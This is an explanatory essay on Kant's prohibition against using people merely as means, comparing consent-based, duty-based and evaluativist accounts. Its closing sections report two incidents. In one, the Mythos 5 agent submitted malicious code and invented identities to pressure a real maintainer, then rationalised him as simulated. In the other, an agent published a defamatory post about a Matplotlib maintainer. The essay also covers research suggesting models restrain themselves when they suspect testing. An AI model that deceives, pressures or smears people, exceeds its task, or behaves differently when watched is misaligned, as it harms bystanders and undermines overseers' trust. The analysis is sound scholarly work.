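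*The Superfluity of Hypothetical Consent* argues that appealing to rational consent counts the same reason twice. Suppose that people could rationally consent to exactly those acts that are permissible on other grounds, and that utilitarians are right about which acts those are. The utilitarian's claim about consent would then be true, but it would be odd to treat it as an extra reason. The benefits would already be the reason, and the possible consent would only be a sign of it. To answer the objection, Parfit would have to show that facts about consent help to *make* acts right or wrong. The author accepts that such a view is defensible, and takes it to be the basic idea of T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. A commenter suggests that the extra reason might come from respect for persons. The author agrees that one could reasonably argue this, but says that Parfit doesn't do so in the chapter.

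In Earthquake, the obvious reason to save Black is that a life is worth more than a leg. When the rescuers add that you could rationally have agreed to lose your leg, they may be offering you a kind of justification, since they asked nothing of you that you couldn't reasonably have asked of yourself. But this is little comfort if you did refuse. The actual and possible consent readings give people some control over what happens to them, whereas Parfit's principle allows the agent to do all the reasoning alone.

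O'Neill's worry about coercing people in the name of their more rational selves applies here too, although Parfit has a partial defence. He claims only that you could rationally have agreed, not that you would have agreed if you were rational. This claim is more modest, but it makes the principle easier to satisfy, because the agent needs to find only one reasonable way for you to agree.

Parfit thinks some acts may be wrong even though everyone affected could rationally consent to them, so he doesn't present the principle as the whole of morality. *Parfit, Humanity and Consent (IV)* lists voluntary euthanasia among his possible examples.

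### When the agent has something to lose

In Earthquake, the rescuers lose nothing whichever way they choose. Parfit changes the case so that you can save either your own leg or Black's life. Black probably couldn't rationally consent to your saving your leg. If so, the principle implies that you must give up your leg. In another variant, the leg belongs to your child, and the principle seems to imply that you must let your child lose it. Parfit concedes that we may find both results hard to believe.

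Such cases are common in everyday life. In *On What Matters*, Parfit considers someone who could spend $200 on an evening out or give it to an aid agency that would save a stranger from death or blindness. The stranger could hardly consent rationally to the evening out, and the same choice will arise next week with another stranger.

This appears to conflict with Parfit's own theory of reasons. On that theory, your personal reasons are strong enough to give you sufficient reason to save your leg, but under the Consent Principle that choice is wrong. Elsewhere, Parfit counts it against a moral principle if it often condemns what we have sufficient reason to do, and he regards the question of what we have most reason to do as more fundamental than the question of what morality requires. On his theory of reasons, what an agent can rationally choose depends only on the agent's own reasons, whereas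 under the Consent Principle, whether the act is wrong depends on everyone's reasons. The more people an act affects, the more likely it is that at least one of them couldn't rationally accept what the agent could rationally choose.

This is not quite a contradiction, because you also have sufficient reason to save Black and so could obey the principle without being irrational. One of two rational choices might still be morally wrong, as often seems to be the case. But Parfit can't easily give this reply, because he has used the same kind of conflict to argue against other principles.

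Parfit considers two ways to soften the principle. In his lectures he suggests that if people could not rationally consent to an act, this might count strongly against it without always making it wrong. A parent's special duty to a child could then outweigh the lack of rational consent. In the book he considers an exception for acts that would impose too great a burden on the agent, though according to *Parfit, Humanity and Consent (IV)* he doesn't make clear enough what "too great" means. Either change would give more believable answers about the leg, but the principle would no longer tell us by itself whether an act is wrong. We would have to weigh burdens and special duties, as we would without it.

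### More Kantian versions

Parfit's account of reasons owes little to Kant, and some philosophers have tried to keep the rational consent test while explaining it in Kant's terms. According to *Parfit, Humanity and Consent (III)*, John Rawls proposed that we can rationally consent to an act if and only if we could will the agent's maxim to be a universal law. He relied on Kant's claim that his formulas all state the same law. Parfit rejects the proposal because he thinks the Formula of Humanity adds something new. According to the post, he needed to argue for this, since Kant scholars have long disagreed about whether it does.

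Claudia Blöser defends a version of the rational consent test that applies directly to the prohibition on using people merely as means. As Kleingeld reports it, we use people merely as means if they could not rationally consent "on the basis of [their] intellectual selves". The prohibition is meant to protect humanity, which Blöser takes to be our rational nature rather than whatever we happen to want. When a person refuses something only because of desires unrelated to reason, the refusal doesn't express his rational nature, so the prohibition doesn't protect it. On this view, actual consent has moral force only when it expresses that nature.

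The rational consent test explains why agreement sometimes isn't enough. Blöser thinks that on an actual consent account we can't properly criticise sweatshop owners, or traders who overcharge thirsty people for water, because their workers and customers agree to the terms. Kleingeld has to reply that such agreement isn't genuine, and she grants that this is debatable. Blöser can avoid that debate by asking whether the worker's rational nature could endorse the bargain.

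Kleingeld raises two challenges to Blöser. The first, which she puts to all her rivals, is textual. Kant's phrase "cannot possibly agree" also fits Kleingeld's own reading, so Blöser would need passages that favour rational consent in particular.

The second challenge is that Blöser's test seems to eliminate strict duties. Rich misers have a duty to help people in need, so they could rationally consent to your taking some of their money and giving it to the poor, even if they object. The test therefore seems to imply that you don't use them merely as means. But if you took money from good Kantians who were already spending it on worthy causes, and kept it for yourself, you would use them merely as means. Whether stealing is wrong would then depend on the victim's character and the thief's plans, but Kant thought stealing was strictly forbidden. Kleingeld says you should find a permissible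 way to help the poor, and notes that Kant wanted the state to provide for people who can't meet their basic needs, so they don't have to depend on charity or "moral vigilantism".

The second challenge is stronger. Blöser might reply by requiring more than Parfit does. Kant's duty to help others leaves people some choice about whom to help and how. A miser therefore *could* rationally let you have his money for the poor, but he is not rationally *required* to, since he could meet his duty by giving to somebody else. If an agent may override a refusal only when the person rationally must agree, as Formosa holds, the miser keeps his money. White would keep her life too, since Parfit never claims that she would have to jump. But the woman with the light in her eyes would then have to move if the stranger objected, because he is not rationally required to shade her.

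## Accounts on which consent does not decide the matter

If the woman owes the stranger nothing that would stop her from using him as a screen, she may stay where she is whether or not he consents. Melissa Seymour Fahmy builds a general account on this idea. She believes philosophers have read too much into the false promise, one of Kant's examples of using someone merely as a means. Consent matters there because nobody may take the lender's money without it. But some of our duties don't depend on consent, so a consent test that fits the lender's case won't fit every case.

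### Duties that consent can lift

Fahmy borrows a distinction from the legal philosopher Victor Tadros. On his definition, X typically owes Y a *consent-sensitive* duty not to do something when:

- X owes Y a duty not to do it,
- Y can release X from that duty by consenting,
- and X wrongs Y by doing it without Y's consent, but not by doing it with Y's consent.

Other people can release us from most duties about their bodies and property by consenting. Consent can make what would otherwise be theft a loan, or what would otherwise be battery a massage or a boxing match. A *consent-insensitive* duty is one from which the other person can't release us.

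On Fahmy's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, X uses Y merely as a means if and only if X uses Y as a means and in doing so violates a duty, of either kind, that X owes to Y. She adopts Kerstein's definition of using someone, so she accepts that a passer-by who resuscitates a collapsed jogger uses the jogger. But he violates no duty to her, and he has a duty to help people who can't decide for themselves by protecting them from immediate harm and restoring their agency if he can. A police officer who makes a lawful arrest is carrying out the duties of the office, and wrongs the suspect only by overstepping them, for instance by using too much force.

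Fahmy also uses a case from Japa Pallikkathayil. You look out of the window to see whether people in the street are wearing coats, to decide how to dress. They haven't agreed to help you and can't refuse, but hardly anyone would say that you wrong them. On the duty-based account, you use them merely as means only if people in a public street have a claim to privacy that your glance violates. Fahmy's account handles the jogger, the arrest and the coats in the same way, whereas actual and possible consent accounts must be specially modified to handle them.

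### Duties that consent cannot lift

According to an old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, nobody wrongs a person who has consented. Fahmy has to show that this is false, and she needs a criterion for the exceptions, not just a list of acts she finds repugnant. Tadros suggests that whether my consent to a harm makes it permissible depends partly on whether I would violate a duty to myself by inflicting that harm on myself for the same goal. This proposal fits Kant's view that we have duties to ourselves and can't release ourselves from them, since a duty I could cancel whenever I liked wouldn't bind me.

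To find these duties, Fahmy goes back to Kant's reason for regarding people as ends in themselves, which is their capacity for morality. A person violates a duty to herself if she damages that capacity, or if she denies her standing as someone above mere things and equal to everyone else. The argument about consensual killing then runs as follows:

1. Killing myself would destroy my capacity for morality, so I have a duty to myself not to do it for the sake of some optional end.
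2. If I do it anyway, I use myself merely as a means.
3. If you kill me for the sake of that end, you use me merely as a means too.
4. My consent doesn't change this, because I have no power to waive the duty.

Nelson (2018), in *On the Practical Irrational of Immorality*, discusses Armin Meiwes, who in 2001 killed and ate a man who had answered his online advertisement for a willing victim. Other men had answered it earlier and backed out, and Meiwes had let them go. So he made the killing depend on the victim's agreement, and the victim had a real chance to refuse. Kleingeld could reply that Meiwes wanted a willing victim because that was his fantasy, not as a matter of moral principle, a qualification she complains that Fahmy omits when restating her view. But it is hard to believe that Meiwes would have treated the man any better if he had required consent on principle.

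Fahmy's argument is less decisive about the act-utilitarian who volunteers for a deadly experiment run by a conscientious doctor. It covers killing for optional ends, and Kant thinks we have a duty to promote other people's happiness, so the volunteer's end may not be optional. Kant described a man with rabies who killed himself so that he wouldn't harm others in his madness, and left open whether the man had acted wrongly. Fahmy also allows that some assisted dying may be permissible, since a terminally ill patient may be about to lose the capacity that the duty protects. We therefore have to settle what people may sacrifice their lives for before we can apply her account to the volunteer.

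Fahmy is more convincing on slavery. Kleingeld says that nobody should agree to become a slave or an accomplice in a deception, but Fahmy points out that these agreements fail in different ways. If you lend a swindler your car for a fraud, you act wrongly, but he hasn't stolen the car and doesn't wrong you by driving it. The mother who agrees to be a rich man's slave in return for her children's schooling can't give him a right to own her, so he wrongs her whenever he uses her as his property, however freely she agreed.

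Fahmy treats respect in the same way. Kant writes that we may demand respect from others but must not forfeit it, and she infers that we can't release other people from their duty to respect us. If a man ridicules a servile colleague to distract attention from his own failings, he uses the colleague merely as a means, even if the colleague says he doesn't mind. This is the right result for servile people, who are a difficult case for the actual and possible consent readings. But consent sometimes affects whether mockery is disrespectful. A man who asks his friends to make fun of him at his birthday dinner hasn't given up his claim to respect, and they don't violate it by doing so.

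Tadros's proposal might also be too broad. As *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* notes, Kant counts gluttony among the ways of using oneself merely as a means, so a restaurant that profits from a glutton would also seem to use him merely as a means. The restaurant probably passes Fahmy's narrower test, because overeating at dinner doesn't destroy the glutton's capacity for morality. It is less clear whether a bar that keeps serving a man until he can't stand would pass.

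### Whether the account is circular

On Fahmy's account, we need to know our duties before we can tell whether someone is using a person merely as a means. Yet Kant presented the Formula of Humanity as a version of the supreme principle of morality, from which our duties are supposed to follow.

Fahmy accepts that we need to know some duties before we can tell whether someone is being used merely as a means, and compares this with coercion. A shopkeeper who threatens to call the police unless you pay for your groceries is not coercing you wrongfully, but we know this only because we know you owe him the money. She denies that her account is circular, because the duties come from the other half of the formula, which requires us to treat humanity as an end. That requirement gives us duties not to kill or degrade people. On her account, someone who violates one of these duties in the course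 of using a person uses that person merely as a means.

This answers the charge of circularity, provided that the first step doesn't rely on the second. It is less secure as a reading of Kant, because Fahmy reverses the order of reasoning in the *Metaphysics of Morals*. Kant says there that people have dignity *because* nobody may use a human being merely as a means, and Kahn observes that Kant usually derives duties in that work directly from the prohibition.

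She also derives only a few duties from the positive half. Many everyday cases depend on property or privacy rights, and she agrees with Pallikkathayil that these rights depend partly on political decisions. If an AI agent secretly tests sales emails on strangers, it uses them merely as means only if they have a right not to be tested on. Fahmy's account is useful for identifying the right at issue, but it doesn't establish whether the strangers have that right.

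### Doing without a test

Kahn agrees that consent can't define what it is to use someone merely as a means, but he doesn't think anything else can either. He finds no duty derived from a consent condition in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant's fullest discussion of our duties. This is a difficulty for the consent readings, although Kleingeld can cite Kant's remarks there on contracts with servants.

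Derivations based on consent assume that an action uses someone merely as a means if and only if it fails the consent condition. *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* proposes dropping this premise without replacing it. We would then judge directly whether an action uses someone merely as a means. We could mention a lack of consent when explaining our judgement, but it would be neither necessary nor sufficient for the action to use someone merely as a means.

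Kahn thinks this judgement involves interpreting what an action means in light of the agent's culture, beliefs, character and intentions. He compares it to how the US Supreme Court interprets "cruel and unusual punishment" by evolving standards of decency, which led the Court in 2005 to rule out the death penalty for juvenile offenders.

One objection is that this leaves us with only intuitions about particular cases. Kahn replies that applying any principle takes judgement, including a consent condition, since someone must decide whether a particular "yes" counts. That is true, but a test can still narrow a disagreement. If two people disagree about whether a researcher used her subjects merely as means, a consent condition gives them a reason to find out what she told the subjects. Relying on cultural norms is also risky when the culture is at fault, as Kant's was about slavery.

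### Regarding someone as a tool

Parfit takes the word "merely" literally. On his rough definition, we use someone merely as a means if we use her and also regard her as a mere tool. We regard her as a mere tool if we disregard her welfare and anything we morally owe her, and would treat her in whatever way served our purposes. A kidnapper who would do anything to his victim for the ransom is a clear example.

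Parfit imagines a gangster who buys a cup of coffee and would rob the barista if it were worth the trouble. The gangster treats the barista merely as a means, but he pays and leaves, and Parfit concludes that only his attitude is wrong, not what he does. If Parfit is right, people can use others merely as means without acting wrongly, which Kant denied.

On Robert Audi's similar definition, we treat a person merely as a means when our motives are purely instrumental, we have no concern for any other aspect of what we are doing, and we are disposed not to acquire such a concern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that both definitions fail to cover Kant's own example. A borrower might lie to a lender to get money but refuse to do so if it would bankrupt the lender. This borrower doesn't regard the lender as a mere tool, but Kant would still say that the borrower uses the lender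 merely as a means.

Parfit accepts results of this kind. Nelson reports his remark about bandits who robbed Parfit's mother but let her choose which of two rings they would take. Parfit thinks this small kindness shows that they didn't treat her merely as a means, or even come close to doing so. Nelson disagrees, and surely most people robbed this way would too. Letting her choose made the robbery less cruel, but the bandits still took a ring that wasn't theirs.

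Nelson also denies that the gangster does nothing wrong. He relies on Kant's distinction between duties that the law can enforce and duties of virtue, which it can't. The state can make the gangster pay for his coffee but can't make him respect the barista, so he acts legally but still badly. This saves Kant's claim that using someone merely as a means is always wrong. But it is odd to tell the gangster that he shouldn't have bought the coffee, since he should have bought it with a different attitude.

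Nelson calls his own view evaluativist. On this view, an agent treats someone merely as a means by acting in a way that, if the agent thought it through completely, would involve judging some optional end to be worth more than the person's humanity. Nelson takes this from Kant's distinction between price and dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by something else of equal value, but nothing can replace what has dignity.

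In his example, a woman needs a new roof and gets her neighbour to build it by falsely promising to fix his cars. She bypasses his capacity to decide whether to help, so she treats that capacity as worth less than a roof. Nelson thinks this is irrational as well as wrong:

1. We explain the value of most of our ends by pointing to further ends. A flu shot is worth having because health is, and health is worth having partly because we need it to act.
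2. This chain of explanations has to stop at something valuable in itself, and Nelson argues that only our capacity to choose ends for reasons can play this role.
3. The roof therefore has value only because that capacity does, and the neighbour has the capacity too.
4. So the woman contradicts herself if she ranks the roof above it, much like someone who ruins his happiness to get money when money is only good for making him happy.

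Someone who has never thought about any of this doesn't hold contradictory beliefs. Nelson replies that such a person still couldn't extend her beliefs into a full explanation of what she is doing without contradicting herself.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which people who think that pleasure or knowledge is valuable in itself will reject. Even if we accept it, we need to know when an action ranks an end above a person. The woman who uses a stranger as a light screen against his wishes also bypasses his decision. Nelson can say that she doesn't rank her comfort above his humanity, because where she stands isn't properly up to him, whereas the neighbour's labour is up to the neighbour. But then he needs an account of what is up to whom, just as Fahmy does.

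### Whether the prohibition adds anything

Allen Wood thinks that treating people as ends is what matters, and he doubts that anyone can derive a concrete duty from the prohibition on treating them merely as means. Kant held that we treat people permissibly if and only if we treat them as ends in themselves. Anyone who always does this will never use a person merely as a means, so the prohibition seems to add no requirement. *The Permissibility of Deterrence*, a paper on punishment, similarly holds that the most plausible statement of Kant's formula doesn't mention treating people merely as means.

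Fahmy agrees that anyone who uses a person merely as a means also fails to treat that person as an end. But she thinks the phrase "merely as a means" is worth keeping because it picks out the failures that consist in wrongfully using someone. For the same reason, she denies that Kleingeld can count consensual killing as wrong only because it fails to treat the victim as an end. The killer wrongs his victim by using him, and if the phrase doesn't cover that, its purpose is unclear.

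We could probably do without the phrase "merely as means", but we would still need the distinction behind it. A surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up one healthy man has six people to treat as ends. To explain why he must let the five die, we have to say that valuing people as ends rules out using them in certain ways but doesn't require doing whatever would save them, which restates the prohibition.

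### Whether enough lives could outweigh it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which we could save a million people from a nuclear attack by using one person who has no chance to refuse. Kant's prohibition has no exceptions, so if we would be using this person merely as a means, we must let the million die. Kerstein thinks that using someone merely as a means always counts strongly against an act, but that other moral reasons can outweigh it.

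Alexander Guerrero also denies that treating someone merely as a means is always wrong, but for a different reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes, he understands it much as Parfit does, as regarding the person as a tool. On such a view, the gangster's purchase is permissible, and nothing needs to outweigh the prohibition.

Kleingeld holds that we may never use people against their objections, however good the end. Her advice to find a permissible way to help works when the aim is to help the poor, but not when the only way to save a million people is to use one person. Oliver Sensen is more permissive and would allow us to take people's property against their will when this is necessary to save lives or meet basic needs.

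Most people would probably use the one person to save the million, and would also refuse to cut up a healthy man to save five. Kerstein's view allows both judgements, but he has to say roughly how many lives are enough to justify using someone. Not knowing the number is a weak reason to reject his view, since we also can't say exactly how much inconvenience justifies breaking a promise.

On Fahmy's account, whether we use a person merely as a means when we use her to save a million lives depends on whether the duty not to use her still applies. If the duty lapses when so many lives are at stake, we don't wrong her by using her, and so we don't use her merely as a means. The prohibition would remain absolute, but only because we had built the exception into the duty. Kahn similarly says that the prohibition is absolute although Kant's more specific duties have exceptions. If the duty still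 applies but saving the million outweighs it, we do use her merely as a means, and Kerstein is right that this is sometimes permissible.

### People whom nobody uses

Martin Sticker asks what we owe to people we aren't using at all. In *The Use of the Formula of Humanity*, he supports the division Kleingeld has since suggested, in which the prohibition is on "using" people merely as means and the command is about "treating" them as ends, though he thinks even this version has a problem.

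Elsewhere he argues that we also need a prohibition on treating people as mere *things*. The idea comes from Parfit's passing remark that someone who ignores a person in urgent need treats that person like a stone or a heap of rags by the road. Many of the world's poorest people are of no use to anyone rich enough to exploit them, so a rule against exploitation does not help them.

Kant's command to treat people as ends requires us to help others, but it allows us some choice about whom to help and how much. That seems too lenient when a child is drowning in a shallow pond and a bystander could easily pull her out. Sticker thinks a bystander who walks on treats her as a mere thing, because he is indifferent to her even though she badly needs help he could easily give. The bystander doesn't treat her that way if saving her would be extremely dangerous and he would help if it were safer. Since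 nobody can attend to every stranger in need, Sticker thinks we can show concern for distant people by giving to charity or working for political change. His prohibition on treating people as mere things is therefore strict at the pond but leaves some choice elsewhere, and he admits that it doesn't fit neatly into Kant's division between strict and looser duties.

*Blind Spots* adds a category for people who are in the way and whom we treat as mere obstacles. An usher who pushes a spectator aside to reach a falling child treats the spectator as an obstacle, but presumably not merely as one, since the usher wouldn't throw the spectator over the railing to get there sooner.

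## Whether the agent's reasoning counts, and whether an AI system can meet that test

We can say that the usher doesn't treat the spectator *merely* as an obstacle only because we know what she would refuse to do to him. The push would feel the same to him if she had no such limits. Agent-focused tests depend on the agent's reasoning, whereas patient-focused tests depend on the situation of the person affected. The two kinds of test give different answers when the agent is mistaken about consent or does a good thing for a bad reason. AI agents add another difficulty, because they may not have reasons of the kind that agent-focused tests require.

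### Mistakes about consent

Kleingeld imagines two medical researchers. Immanuela, as a matter of principle, experiments only on people who have consented, and she takes proper care to get their consent. But one subject never agreed, because her identical twin consented in her place as a trick. Maleficent cuts corners and experiments on people she believes have not consented. They have in fact consented, but to Maleficent's twin, who kept the records to herself. Kleingeld holds that Immanuela uses nobody merely as a means and that Maleficent uses all her subjects that way. If only actual consent mattered, Immanuela would be using one subject merely as a means and Maleficent would be using none.

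Kleingeld seems right about how the two researchers behave. But Immanuela still experimented on a woman who never agreed to it, and once the woman learns of the trick, she can reasonably demand that Immanuela delete her data. Immanuela's good faith doesn't weaken that demand, so we need to consider the woman's situation too, even if Immanuela didn't treat her "merely as a means".

Irina Schumski calls an account "radical" if only the agent's belief about consent matters, and "moderate" if the belief must also be true. Kleingeld accepts the radical version, and Schumski tests it with a harder case, in which a man has sex with a woman, believing that she consents, although he ought to see from her visible discomfort that she doesn't. Kleingeld replies that agents are responsible for obtaining genuine consent. Somebody else deceived Immanuela, but this man's mistake is his own fault, perhaps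 because he pressured the woman into saying yes or didn't take her "no" seriously. Kleingeld concludes that he uses her merely as a means.

That is the right answer, but it is harder to defend than Kleingeld's examples of fault suggest. Suppose the man put no pressure on the woman, she never said no, and he just wasn't paying attention. He may sincerely hold, on principle, that he will have sex only with women who consent, and think that this woman does. To show that he fails the test, Kleingeld has to say that making your use of a person conditional on her consent includes taking reasonable care to find out whether you have it. How much care is reasonable depends on what there was to notice, so the woman's situation matters to the test after all.

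### Good acts done for bad reasons

Kleingeld also describes a man who resuscitates a collapsed jogger for his own glory. He lets joggers die when saving them would bring him no glory. He can be using this jogger merely as a means even while saving her life, yet nobody would want him to stop.

Kleingeld judges the rescuer's maxim and his outward act separately. The maxim is impermissible, but giving CPR to someone who needs it is "in accord with duty". Kant's shopkeeper similarly charges children the regular price, but out of self-interest. Kant thought such acts deserve praise and encouragement, but not esteem. Kleingeld warns against saying simply that the rescuer "acts rightly", because that could refer to the act, the maxim or both.

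Oliver Sensen thinks that the Formula of Humanity judges only outward conduct. He says we care about other people's attitudes mainly when they are our friends, family, partners or close associates. This is plausible for shopping, where most customers want a fair price and don't care about the shopkeeper's motives. Kleingeld replies by citing Kant's restatement of the formula in terms of maxims and his example of the comfortable person who helps nobody. Her reading fits the text better. She also argues that self-interest leads people to act well only when it suits them, which should matter even to someone who cares only about conduct.

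If the prohibition applies to maxims, however, it isn't obvious how it could forbid stealing regardless of who does it or why. In an argument she calls somewhat tentative, Kleingeld proposes that an outward act is strictly forbidden if people can perform it *only* by using someone merely as a means. A surgeon who takes organs from an unsuspecting healthy man uses him merely as a means, whether the surgeon does it to save more lives or for money, so we don't need to know the motive to know that the act is forbidden. CPR isn't forbidden in this way, because people can also give it on a good maxim.

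The bridge doesn't cover every strict duty. Schumski's example is speeding for fun, which endangers people without using them. Kleingeld says speeding for fun is still strictly forbidden because nobody can do it on a permissible maxim, but that argument relies on the other half of the formula, the requirement to treat people as ends.

Her own example of Immanuela creates a bigger problem. Suppose a forger gives a conscientious surgeon a convincing consent form, and she removes a kidney from a healthy patient who thinks he is having a different operation. At least on Kleingeld's account, the surgeon has taken an organ from an unsuspecting person without using him merely as a means. Since the act can be performed in this way, the bridge doesn't forbid it.

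The obvious fix is to forbid an act if anyone who performed it knowing the facts would be using a person merely as a means. On this version, the deceived surgeon has done something forbidden, though she isn't to blame. We can also judge an act without knowing anything about the agent's mind, which is useful for AI systems that may not have one.

### Whether a machine can act on principle

Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, argues that AI agents should treat the people they serve as beings who can act for moral reasons, not just as holders of preferences to satisfy. If a patient refused a necessary treatment out of fear of the pain, such an agent would first respect her decision and then help her with her fear. But Wright argues that the agent could not itself act for moral reasons, because it will always follow whichever incentives best satisfy the performance measures it was built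 around. People can therefore program a machine to do what is right, but not to choose freely to do it *because* it is right, as Kant's idea of autonomy requires.

If Wright is correct, Kleingeld's account has an odd implication for an AI agent that hires a courier. The agent seems to use the courier, since he has a part in its plan. But it can't act on moral principles, so it can't make this use conditional on his consent as a matter of moral principle. It would then use him merely as a means even if it told him everything, paid him well and would have dropped the job if he had refused. If we instead deny that machines engage in practical reasoning, an AI agent doesn't use anyone, even when it swindles people. Neither answer helps people decide how such an agent should behave.

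Kleingeld's test may not require everything that Wright says machines lack. Kleingeld added the words about moral principle to rule out agents like the research clinic, which respects consent only while it suits its purposes. Developers could try to build a system that still stopped when people refused, even if going ahead would be cheaper and nobody would notice. Kant probably wouldn't have called this acting on principle, but such a system would be much better than the clinic for the people it deals with.

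The other readings require less of the agent:

- The simple version of actual consent requires only that the person agreed, so it applies to machines without any change.
- For Korsgaard's version of possible consent, we can check whether a plan depends on someone's ignorance or powerlessness, whoever or whatever drew it up. O'Neill's version is harder to apply, because we would have to identify a machine's fundamental maxims.
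- The shared-ends reading needs a proximate end, which we can usually work out from the task. Kerstein's hybrid also depends on what the agent could reasonably believe, and for a machine we could ask what its evidence supported.
- Parfit's Consent Principle depends only on the reasons of the people affected. But a machine with no attitudes can't regard anyone as a mere tool, so on his definition it could break the principle without ever using anyone merely as a means.
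- On Fahmy's duty-based account, somebody must owe the person a duty. If machines can't have duties, we have to look for a human being who does.

Kleingeld could also judge machines by their outward acts. An AI agent's act would then be forbidden if a person who knowingly did the same thing would be using someone merely as a means, regardless of what went on inside the machine.

### Who used the maintainer?

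In July 2026, AI agents acted against real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. It allowed internet access and switched off safeguards against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test.

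Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's Claude models, took seventeen of those actions. They occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Nobody had instructed the model to deceive anyone. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

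The plan depended on the maintainer's approval, so by either Kerstein's or Kleingeld's definition, this was an attempt to use a person. It is less clear who was trying to use the maintainer.

The institute was the agent's principal, but it wanted to measure the models' abilities, and its plan didn't involve the maintainer. The institute is more like the careless mine owner, who fails to respect her neighbour but doesn't use her. UK AISI accepts that its set-up contributed to what happened. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended task to solve the challenge. The institute also hadn't told the agent to avoid manipulating people, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

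Anthropic, the developer, was even further removed from the maintainer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusions let them finish their tasks, though they call their evidence relatively indirect because they lacked information about the training. If they are right, Anthropic bears some responsibility for the model's behaviour, but it still had no plan that involved this maintainer.

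The agent seems to have tried to use the maintainer, in the thin sense that its plan gave the maintainer a part to play. If AI agents can't use people, then nobody tried to use the maintainer, which is hard to believe when several invented people were pressing for approval of the code. We can describe the agent this way without blaming it, and we can hold the institute and the company responsible for what they did or failed to do without claiming that they plotted against anyone.

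Sometimes the principal also uses the other person. Suppose a woman tells an AI agent to find someone to collect a package and doesn't care what it tells him. She is counting on a courier to carry the package, though she doesn't know who he will be, and she hasn't made her plan depend on his genuine consent. She would be doing the same if she gave the job to an unscrupulous human assistant. If she just assumes that the agent will be honest, it matters whether she had reason to doubt it. Like the man in Schumski's case, she isn't excused by a mistake she could easily have avoided.

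### The replay

During the incident, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated characters. If it really believed the maintainer was part of the simulation, on Kleingeld's definition it wasn't using a person, just as the woman at the music festival wasn't when she mistook a man for a bag. But its mistake might have been more like that of the man who doesn't notice a woman's discomfort.

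In October 2026, Järviniemi and colleagues published experiments that help distinguish these possibilities. They recreated the moment just before the model submitted the code, in a simulation with no internet access. To the summary of earlier progress that the model was working from, they added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it questions about what it was doing.

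After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. But the additions did not reduce how often it attacked, and with all 16 it continued in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Other models showed a similar gap. Of the seven the researchers compared, six often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. For three of those six, however, there was little or no gap when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

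Mythos 5 also gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. It also argued that no proper exercise would require an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

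Mythos 5's own reasoning produced the mistake that allowed it to carry on, whereas the twin tricked Immanuela. Her case is more like four other incidents, which Anthropic investigated separately. In those tests, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Even there, the excuse would weaken as evidence built up that the internet was real.

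The replay is good evidence that Mythos 5 had no maxim against harming strangers that could limit its conduct in this task. The model could give the right answer about harm, but that didn't change what it did. The order not to attack made much more difference than the facts about the maintainer. The researchers tested the order only together with all 16 additions, so we can't tell how well it would have worked alone.

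The replay doesn't show that the model was aware of the harm while it was attacking, because it gave its answers when the researchers questioned it separately. The models that attacked explicitly reasoned about harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of their attacking runs, depending on the model. Failing to consider harm wouldn't excuse a person on Kleingeld's account, since someone who never thinks about consent hasn't made their actions conditional on it. But developers need to know whether a model overlooks the harm or recognises it and goes ahead, because the two problems may need different solutions.

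The replay also doesn't rule out that some AI system could have such a limit. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 never did, though GPT-5.5 sometimes prepared an attack.

The two models' records are equally clean if we count only what they tried to deliver to outsiders, but their written reasoning differed. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 is therefore more like Kant's shopkeeper, and the researchers warn that models of this kind might attack more often if it were easier. Opus 5.5 seems closer to having the right maxim, provided that its written reasoning reflects what drives its behaviour. However,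 the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. That suspicion could give them a selfish reason to hold back, just as a shopkeeper has a selfish reason to charge the right price if he suspects that his next customer is an inspector.

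## AI agents that act on people who were not asked

Most of the people an AI agent affects have given it no instructions, and many never learn that it exists. If using people without their consent were always wrong, an agent could hardly send an email. In February 2026, one person affected this way published a detailed account of what an agent had done to him.

### The Matplotlib dispute

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, an engineer and one of the volunteers who maintain it, reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that coding agents had produced a surge of poor contributions, which the volunteers struggled to review. The project therefore accepts new code only if a human is involved and can show that they understand the changes.

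An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small change meant to make the library faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an AI agent a personality and leave it to work on their computers and across the internet. Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, notes that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates the incident to 11 February.

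The agent had gone through Shambaugh's code contributions and searched the internet for personal information about him. In the post, which was about 1,100 words long, it argued that he was a hypocrite who felt threatened by AI and was protecting his "little fiefdom". It accused him of prejudice and presented invented details as facts. In a second post, about what it had learned, it wrote that research is "weaponizable" and advised readers to "fight back".

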